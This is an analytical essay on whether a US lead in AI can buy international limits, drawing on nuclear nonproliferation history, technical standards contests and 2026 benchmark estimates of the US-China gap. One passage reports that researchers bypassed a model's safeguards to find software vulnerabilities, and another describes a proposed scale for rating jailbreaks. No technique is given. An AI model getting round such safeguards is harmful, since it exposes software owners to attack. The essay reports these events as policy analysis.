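Tehran says inspections cannot resume while the United States is threatening to attack (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (The Insider, *Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors with the IAEA*, 2026, in Russian). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses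 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

American officials see the outcome more favorably. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that economic pressure on Iran had made further military action unnecessary. In UNN's *Trump named the Iranian nuclear facility that the United States will strike*, President Trump says that Iran has been unable to restore the sites, and threatens to hit another one, under Pickaxe Mountain, if fighting resumes. He may be right about the damage, but without inspectors, outsiders have trouble checking whether Iran is rebuilding elsewhere. The enforcers have overwhelming superiority but no settlement, and they can't clearly see any nuclear work they are trying to prevent.

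Bas and Coe modeled a state that watches another's nuclear program but cannot see it clearly. Without a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. It may wait too long, or it may fight a "mistaken" war against a program that was further from success than it looked. Waiting would be riskier with AI if the last steps toward a dangerous system took weeks rather than years.

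### When the top two have to agree

Efforts to stop other states from building nuclear weapons were most successful after the United States had lost much of its lead. While the United States was far ahead, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and pressed other states to join.

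In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that denial on this scale required the superpowers to collude. It also required most countries to comply willingly, because even two superpowers could coerce only a few. By working together, the superpowers shared the burden of enforcement and, as Julia Macdonald notes in Maddux's forum, prevented either from exploiting the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

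They trace the collusion to trouble with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China. Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, thinks the main cause was instead that the Soviet Union was gradually catching up. While the United States was safe from a Soviet strike, it could safely share control of some nuclear weapons with its European allies. Once it was vulnerable, avoiding war became more important than strengthening the alliance. He thinks Moscow worried mostly about a nuclear-armed West Germany.

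If Nuti is right, a shrinking lead can make joint enforcement easier, because the leader then has more to gain from stability. An American lead over China could make it harder by persuading Washington that it doesn't need a partner, or Beijing that the rules exist to keep it behind. The nuclear example is also limited, because Moscow and Washington each kept thousands of bombs while agreeing to stop other countries from getting them. A joint rule against dangerous AI would be harder to accept if it also applied to the two enforcers.

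The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that nuclear nonproliferation depended on superpower cooperation, which competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding.

A leading country can probably enforce limits by itself on its own companies, on allies that depend on it, and on small states that no other great power will defend or supply. Once a target can turn to the second power for protection, chips or models, the leader needs that power's agreement. With AI, this may happen early, because Chinese companies already release capable models that anyone can download. Even with a two-year lead, the United States could not keep a capability from the rest of the world once a Chinese company had released a model that had it.

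## What a modest lead can do in setting agendas and technical standards

Getting others to adopt a technical standard takes much less power than getting them to limit AI, because they often want a common standard anyway. If two companies' AI systems can't exchange data, both companies lose customers, so each may prefer the other's format to having no common format. They still disagree about whose format to use, and a modest lead can be enough to decide that.

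### Why standards take less power than limits

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states negotiating over global communications mostly disagreed about which deal on the "Pareto frontier" to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained the outcome. A deal is on this frontier if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

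The table shows an invented example. In each cell, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

| | China uses the American standard | China uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the American standard** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **United States uses the Chinese standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

China would prefer that both countries use the Chinese standard. But if American companies adopt their own standard first and won't switch, China gets a payoff of 2 by joining them and 1 by going its own way, so it joins. Washington doesn't have to make any threats, and neither country gains by leaving later.

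A limit on training creates different incentives:

| | China limits training | China keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits training** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States keeps training** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by training, whatever the other does. If the United States limits its training first, China gets a payoff of 4 by continuing to train and 3 by limiting its own. Moving first therefore doesn't help, and the leader has to change the payoffs with threats, offers or verification.

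The lead can also be shorter, because it only has to last until enough others have adopted the standard to make switching expensive. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the example of electrical plugs. Moving the world to a single design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new outlets throughout many countries.

A follower with a large home market is harder to win over. China would refuse to join if using its own standard alone were worth 2.5 to it instead of 1. A very large lead can also work against a common rule, because a state that can act alone has little reason to negotiate. Krasner found that states created no regime for radio broadcasting or for remote sensing by satellite, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles.

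### Who wins in standards bodies

Büthe and Mattli tested whether the most powerful countries get the standards they want. They studied two private organizations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which together produce about 80% of international product standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The companies came from five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices. They received 1,385 responses, from about 32% of those contacted.

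American companies reported more often than European ones that the first draft of a new standard differed from their own practice. On a five-point scale, where 2 means "sometimes" and 3 means "about half of the time", the American average was 2.42 and the European average 2.06. This is evidence against the idea that market size decides the outcome, because new standards would then mostly copy what American companies already did.

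Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organizes standard-setting at home. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations, which share news about international standards only with their members. A European country usually has one national body, which passes information to companies and combines their views into a single position. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which companies can influence the technical content, 83% of European companies typically knew about a forthcoming standard, compared with less than 70% of American ones. Companies that hear about a standard late are at a serious disadvantage because committees don't reopen questions settled earlier unless members reject the whole draft.

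The pattern reverses in financial reporting, according to Büthe and Mattli's 2011 summary of their wider project, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, in The Regulatory Review. American interests tend to prevail there because American institutions are better at informing companies and agreeing on one position. *The New Global Rulers*, also by Büthe and Mattli, concludes that influence in these bodies comes from timely information and a unified position, not from a state's economic power.

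This conclusion may not apply fully to a very unequal contest, because Büthe and Mattli compare the United States and Europe, which they consider about equally powerful. Governments also played little part in setting the standards in the study, but they will presumably care a great deal about tests for dangerous AI. The study does show that a country can waste its advantages by arriving late or failing to agree at home.

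### Wi-Fi against WAPI

The technological leader won the contest over wireless security. In May 2003 China issued security standards for wireless networks, based on a domestic technology called WAPI, and planned to make them compulsory that December. Beijing postponed the deadline to June 2004 after meetings with industry, according to *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for an American industry group. *More WiFi* (Route Fifty, 2006) reports that China backed down after a standoff with Washington over whether companies such as Intel would have to use WAPI in China.

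China then asked ISO to make WAPI an international standard. WAPI was competing with 802.11i, a Wi-Fi security standard that was already catching on, developed by the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. In March 2006 ISO's members chose 802.11i. InformationWeek reported that 86% supported it and 22% supported WAPI. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI eight votes out of 25, or 32%, but China lost clearly by either count. A major concern among voters was that WAPI's security protocols were not open enough. In June the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting on its appeal.

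Even so, Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported that China planned to keep using WAPI at home, partly to rely less on foreign technology. The leader had won the international standard but could not make China abandon its own.

### How an American protocol spread to China

OpenAI failed to set a standard even though it had an early lead in models. In March 2023, the month it released GPT-4, it introduced plugins that let outside developers connect their services to ChatGPT. In January 2024 it replaced the plugins with customized chatbots that ran only inside its own product. According to KrASIA's *As AI agents multiply, is MCP the protocol to watch?*, this closed approach has not worked.

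Anthropic took the opposite approach in November 2024, when it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for anyone to use. MCP is a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data, such as maps. It attracted little attention until February 2025, when several popular programming tools adopted it. OpenAI announced its support on March 27, and Google followed about a week later.

Chinese companies were nearly as fast to support MCP. By late April, five months after its release, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu had all announced support. Alibaba's cloud business was using it to connect models to more than 50 services, according to *Alibaba Cloud’s AI Models Power Real-world Applications Across Industries in China*, a post on Alizila, the company's own news site.

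Control of the protocol has since become less American. Anthropic handed MCP to a new nonprofit, the Agentic AI Foundation, which was announced with eight top-tier members, all American companies (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Huawei and Lenovo joined at the second tier in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Alibaba did so in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). By October Alibaba was contributing technology to the foundation alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

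Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows that an American company can set a standard that China's largest AI companies adopt within months. Those companies adopted it willingly, so its spread isn't evidence of leverage. Anthropic won't serve firms with majority Chinese ownership, but it can't stop them from using an open protocol. Washington can't threaten to take MCP away either, because of the same openness that helped it spread.

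In July 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies signed a Chinese pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). American and Chinese agents can therefore use the same protocol to connect while following different rules of conduct.

### Exports, open models and access that Washington can withdraw

Exports can also spread standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. A country that ran its public services on such a package would have a reason to accept American security requirements.

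JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China on wide adoption of cheap models that are "good enough". The bank thinks the growing market share of open Chinese models is giving China influence over standards. That seems plausible, since developers tend to build tools for the models they already use. But anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, so wide adoption gives Beijing little to threaten with.

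American companies usually keep their best models on their own servers, so customers can lose access quickly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

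The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports company tests showing that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order denied foreigners little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, at first returned only for selected American organizations.

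Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government got concessions from Anthropic, including earlier access to future models for testing. It was not seeking anything from another country, so the episode is weak evidence about whether withholding models would work on Beijing.

It may still have weakened the American offer to everyone else. In an invented example, an American model is worth 10 a day to a foreign ministry, and a downloadable Chinese model is worth 8. Losing the American model for 18 days a year would lower its average value to about 9.5, still more than 8. But if each lost day also did 40 in damage by disrupting the ministry's work, the average would fall to about 7.5, and the ministry should choose the Chinese model. As with offers to a rival, doubts about future supply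 increase the lead that the supplier needs.

### From shared tests to limits

The leader usually discovers new dangers first, which helps it decide what others discuss. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security holes to release publicly. Chinese state media were skeptical at first but then acknowledged its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). The Trump administration began to consider having the government vet new models. A country can also promote an agenda without being ahead, as China did when it began pushing for a UN body on AI soon after ChatGPT appeared.

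The leader can also write the first definitions. After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes the work will offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". If Büthe and Mattli's findings carry over, Chinese developers would have the most influence over such a scale if they joined now, and little reason to feel bound by it if others finished it without them.

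Government institutes could spread common testing methods. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and revised versions. The United States and China could agree to use the same tests without exchanging the results, which would reduce the risk of revealing technical secrets. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, notes that it is hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information that helps develop AI. Sharing results would probably require inspections, or reports to an international umpire on data center activity.

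Common tests could make a later limit easier to enforce. In the training-limit example, a country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 4, but only 2 if its rival detects this and resumes training. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of detection is above 50%. Two governments that already agree on how to test a model and what counts as a dangerous result would have fewer ways to dispute a violation. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would also work better if both used the same definition of an incident.

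But detection helps only if each government prefers mutual limits to a race. A government that expects to win the race, and so values it at 3.5 instead of 2, would refuse mutual limits worth 3 even if it could detect every violation. Shared tests might change its mind if they showed that its own models were dangerous, but they might also convince it that it was winning. Ding thinks real momentum for global standards usually comes only after a tragic accident, and points to those that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster in 1984 and the Chernobyl reactor meltdown in 1986.

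## What American predominance obtained after 1945 and what it did not

In 1945 the United States wanted a new monetary system, a new world organization and international control of atomic energy. These aims went far beyond common technical standards, and the United States had a larger lead than any that American AI companies hold today.

### How far ahead the United States was

The war had wrecked much of Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, but it had made the United States richer. According to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the country produced about a third of the world's goods and more than half of its manufactured goods. It also held $20 billion in gold, nearly two-thirds of the world's reserves.

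The United States alone had the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. That monopoly lasted just over four years, twice the upper end of Anthropic's range for an AI lead. The Soviet Union had no bomb during that time, whereas a follower in AI has a somewhat worse model.

The United States had very few bombs at first. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts six in 1945, 11 in 1946 and 32 in 1947, though fewer were ready to use. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

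The American atomic monopoly partly made up for a shortage of troops. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the U.S. Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. The Soviet Union kept large armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to President Truman, warned that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviets would have the stronger forces.

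### What it got from countries that needed help

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to tie their currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. They also agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to countries short of foreign currency. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted a fund that would give debtors generous credit and press creditors to adjust too. The United States, the main creditor, got most of what it wanted. The IMF started with $8.8 billion, much closer to the $5 billion in the American plan than to the roughly $26 billion in overdrafts that Keynes's plan would have allowed.

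The Soviet delegates signed as well, but Moscow never ratified the agreement. It could do without the IMF's loans.

Britain couldn't do without American money. The United States had ended its wartime aid in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, and Britain had used up most of its dollars. Keynes hoped for a gift but got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest. In return, Britain had to join the Bretton Woods system and let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from current trade for dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. The Bretton Woods agreement allowed countries about five years to make this change, so the United States used the loan to get an earlier deadline that Britain had avoided in that agreement.

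Britain made the pound convertible on July 15, 1947, as the loan required. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, which drained the loan, and the government suspended convertibility five weeks later, on August 20. The United States accepted the suspension because a bankrupt Britain would have been of little use to it. The pound did not become convertible again for foreign holders until the end of 1958. Britain finished repaying the loan in 2006. The United States had enough leverage to get Britain to sign the loan agreement, but Britain could not keep the agreement's most important condition.

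The United States also led the design of the United Nations and accepted limits on itself in doing so. American experts looked for a way to let the Security Council act on security matters over a great power's objection. Wu recounts that every formula failed because the administration would not let others send American forces into action without its consent. All five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, therefore got a veto.

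In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that self-restraint of this kind made the postwar order acceptable. A country that has just won a war can extract concessions from weaker states while it is strong, but they will resist as they recover. If it instead joins institutions that give them a say and make its own behavior more predictable, it gives up some immediate gains in exchange for an order that other countries may still support once its advantage has shrunk.

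Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) puts more weight on strength. It describes American officials who wanted their country to stay stronger than any rival because they feared the Soviet Union would take control of the industry and resources of Europe and Asia. In this account, the institutions served American security, and Western Europeans accepted them largely because they needed dollars and protection.

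The British loan fits both accounts. Washington imposed a harsh condition because it could, then relaxed it when the condition threatened an ally's economy. From 1948, the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe aid, mostly as grants. I'm cautious about crediting restraint alone, though, because it is hard to find a case in which the United States showed restraint toward a country that didn't need it.

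The United States had limited influence even over allies that depended on it. During the war, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to full collaboration on atomic energy afterward. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took this to cover only basic science, and that summer Congress made most sharing illegal. Britain, which was taking the American loan that year, decided to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

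### The bomb at the negotiating table

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. Byrnes wanted changes to the governments of Soviet-controlled Romania and Bulgaria before the United States would recognize them. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the meeting was a disaster for any hope that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. At one tense moment Molotov asked Byrnes if he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". The conference ended in early October with little progress.

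Byrnes had made no explicit threat, and it is hard to see what he could credibly have threatened. Nobody in Moscow would have believed that the United States would bomb Soviet cities over the Romanian cabinet. He soon began to retreat, and in December he settled for token changes to the two governments. By the end of 1949, Communists ruled both countries, as well as Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

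A trade worked better. In Moscow that December, the United States wanted a new UN atomic energy commission to proceed in stages, while the Soviet Union wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto. Each accepted the other's demand. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record Byrnes agreeing to the Soviet demand on December 23. Both sides could accept the trade because it did not yet commit either to give anything up.

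Moscow also gave way in Iran. It withdrew its troops from the north in May 1946, after Iran had complained to the Security Council and promised Moscow an oil concession. The demand was narrow and came with an offer, although Iran's parliament later rejected the concession.

### What the Baruch Plan proposed

The American plan for atomic energy began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. They concluded that inspection alone would not work, because most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each country intended. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any country that ran such a plant itself would then clearly be breaking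 the rules, and the consultants thought other countries would have about a year's warning before it had enough bombs to be a serious threat.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments that no country could veto. In his speech of June 14, 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he laid out an order of steps that can be summarized as follows:

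1. The United States would reveal enough science for the commission to discuss the plan, and more once countries had ratified a treaty.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and bring them under its control.
3. It would take over the management of every plant capable of producing dangerous amounts of bomb material.
4. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

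Baruch gave no dates for the stages. The commission's majority later proposed that the commission itself decide when each one was complete. Ten of its 12 members voted for the majority's plan, so the Soviet Union could expect the others to outvote it on whether the Americans had to disarm yet.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the reverse order. All countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, leaving control for later. Each country would also pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto.

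Each country would also pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto.

### Why each side refused

Each plan ordered its steps to protect the side that proposed it if the other side cheated. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then found a reason to keep them, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and its chance to catch up. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm.

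Even the last step would not have made the two countries equal. Lilienthal's consultants reassured Washington that much of its advantage lay in practical experience, which no treaty could take away. If the system broke down early, the working plants would still be on American soil. The United States kept building and testing bombs during the talks, including a test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific 17 days after Baruch's speech.

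A fairer order probably would not have changed Stalin's mind. In August 1945 he had started a crash program to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his cables with Molotov to show how closely both men followed the talks. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification, and Stalin soon endorsed international inspection in principle. But he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and offering an alternative served that purpose whether or not he wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

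The inspections Moscow proposed in 1947 were mostly periodic visits to sites each country had declared, with little provision for finding secret ones. The table shows the Soviet response alongside Gartner's count of American bombs.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet response to the majority plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | Abstained in the commission |
| 1947 | 32 | Voted against it in the commission |
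| 1948 | 110 | Vetoed it in the Security Council |
| 1949 | 235 | Tested a bomb in August, and the talks ended in November |

The American nuclear stockpile grew more than twentyfold while the Soviet position hardened. The growing stockpile didn't necessarily cause the hardening, since other disputes, including the one over Berlin, also got worse in these years, but it clearly didn't produce concessions.

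### How long Americans thought they had

In May 1945 a committee advising Truman on the bomb considered how soon the Soviet Union could build one. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had estimated three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely, which Conant called "highly unsafe". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three months later.

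Groves was optimistic partly because he doubted that the Soviets could find enough uranium. He had worked to bring the world's high-grade ore under American and British control. The Soviets mined poorer ore in Central Asia and also took uranium from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Better information might have corrected him, but the Soviet Union let in few foreigners and published nothing about its program. In July 1949, less than two months before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

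The error affected how hard Washington tried to reach a settlement. Wu records that Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians seemed to know little about atomic energy, and suggests that such assessments influenced American policy. A government that expects to stay ahead for 20 years has little reason to make early concessions. But only about 38 months of the monopoly remained when Baruch spoke, and the UN talks lasted 41 months. In terms of the inequality at the start, Washington misjudged both how fast its lead was shrinking and how long the talks would take.

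Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly, but probably by less than half. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. The Soviets still had to find the uranium and build the reactors themselves. Wu quotes Herbert York, an American weapons physicist who at first thought espionage was by far the main reason for Soviet speed. Later Soviet successes in other fields made him less sure, and he noted that it is always easier to do something once somebody has shown it can be done. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the stolen information by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

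By Holloway's estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the American nuclear monopoly from four years to six or seven. The extra time might have allowed a different negotiation, but Stalin would have had the same reason to wait.

### Why the United States did not attack

The model of bargaining described earlier suggests that a country about to lose a large advantage may fight to keep it. Some Americans wanted the United States to do so. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before the weapons became a threat. In August 1950 the secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, but the administration disowned his remarks. Truman said the following week that the country did not believe in preventive war.

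The military case for attacking the Soviet Union was weak. In May 1949 a committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, rejected a surprise attack for similar reasons and added that many Americans would find it repugnant.

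The wrong estimates may have helped keep the peace too. Anyone who believed Groves's estimate saw no urgent need to attack in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb and was most vulnerable. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs then, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had tested its own.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The United States got the most from countries that needed money or protection soon. It got little from the Soviet Union, which needed neither urgently and expected to have a bomb before long. Britain's bomb shows, however, that even a dependent ally may refuse to give up a technology it considers vital.

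The comparison with the years after 1945 may exaggerate how much a lead in AI could achieve against China. Stalin rejected American terms when he had no nuclear weapons, whereas Beijing could retaliate against an attack. The American lead in AI is also far smaller than its nuclear lead was after 1945.

In other respects, the comparison may understate the strength of an AI lead. An atomic bomb has few uses besides destruction, and nuclear power was still years away in 1946, so Baruch had few immediate benefits to offer. Access to better AI models or chips would benefit China's economy at once. The value of an atomic monopoly also fell sharply once the follower built its first bomb, whereas a country that matches today's best AI models may still be behind next year's.

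Washington also did not try very hard to buy Soviet agreement. Molotov asked for a $6 billion credit in January 1945, and the Soviet Union never got one. The Marshall Plan was nominally open to Moscow in 1947, but joining meant sharing economic data and planning with the West, and Stalin refused. The postwar years are therefore better evidence of what a threatening advantage can do to a patient rival than of what a generous offer could have achieved.

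## How far ahead the leading AI country is, and how that is measured

A lead in AI is easier to measure than the American nuclear lead was after 1945, because American and Chinese companies sell or give away most of their models and anyone can test them. Still, 2026 estimates of the AI lead range from about two to nine months, mostly because they measure different things.

### From test scores to months

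An evaluator measures a lead in months by giving both countries' models the same tests and counting the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark tests into one score. Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and was never less than four months.

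The method leaves room for judgment because new models arrive in jumps. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 142.7 one month earlier. R1 was therefore four months behind the American model that scored just below it and one month behind the one that scored just above it. A straight line between the two American scores puts R1 about three months behind. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores because the other two methods over- or underestimate the gap.

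A gap in months can also look smaller than the same gap in points. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months and eight points behind closed ones. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. When the leader releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps at once, while the gap in months grows by only a day each day.

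### What distorts the result

The measured lead depends most on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance and included private tests that developers could not have trained on.

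The gap also varied greatly by subject. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test can't show how far ahead the best models are when they score near its maximum. DeepSeek's model scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a set of mostly secret abstract reasoning puzzles, and 32% to 71% on a cybersecurity test.

In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a public benchmark. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year, so Chinese models clearly improved on this test. But a 3% gap in scores could represent a few weeks of progress or many months.

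Developers can also tune models to do well on tests. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on rarer ones, which makes the real gap larger than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, thinks its own tests slightly underrate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

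### The latest estimates

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

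Two later estimates differ. A September report by Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Barry's tests differ from the British ones, so comparing his result with the British one doesn't show that the gap grew after July.

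The most recent scores come from late November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The article suggests that China could fall nine months behind if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, but this is the outlet's own guess.

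| Date | Comparison | Gap | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models | 3 months | ECI | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | China and the United States | 7 months on average since 2023 | ECI | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks in five fields | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average since January | ECI | Epoch AI |
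| July 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the frontier | 4 months | Mozilla report | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | China and the United States | 3% of the score | LiveBench | Mint |
| November 2026 | Open and closed models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch's cybersecurity index | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points | Artificial Analysis index | Tom's Hardware |

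Half of these estimates compare open and closed models rather than countries. Epoch found that the gap between open and closed models closely resembled the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the best American ones were closed. That may be changing, as Alibaba, for example, keeps its large Qwen 4 model on its own servers. If China's best model were closed, comparing open and closed models would make China look further behind than it is.

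The comparisons between countries compare only the best company in each, so the American lead could depend on a single company. In November it didn't, because OpenAI, Google and Meta also had models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether the gap grew or shrank after R1

On Epoch's index, the gap grew during 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was one to four months behind in January. In December, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. CAISI estimated that the gap was about eight months in April 2026, and its chart showed the gap widening. The Decoder pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap, and that CAISI, as a government agency, probably has its own political agenda.

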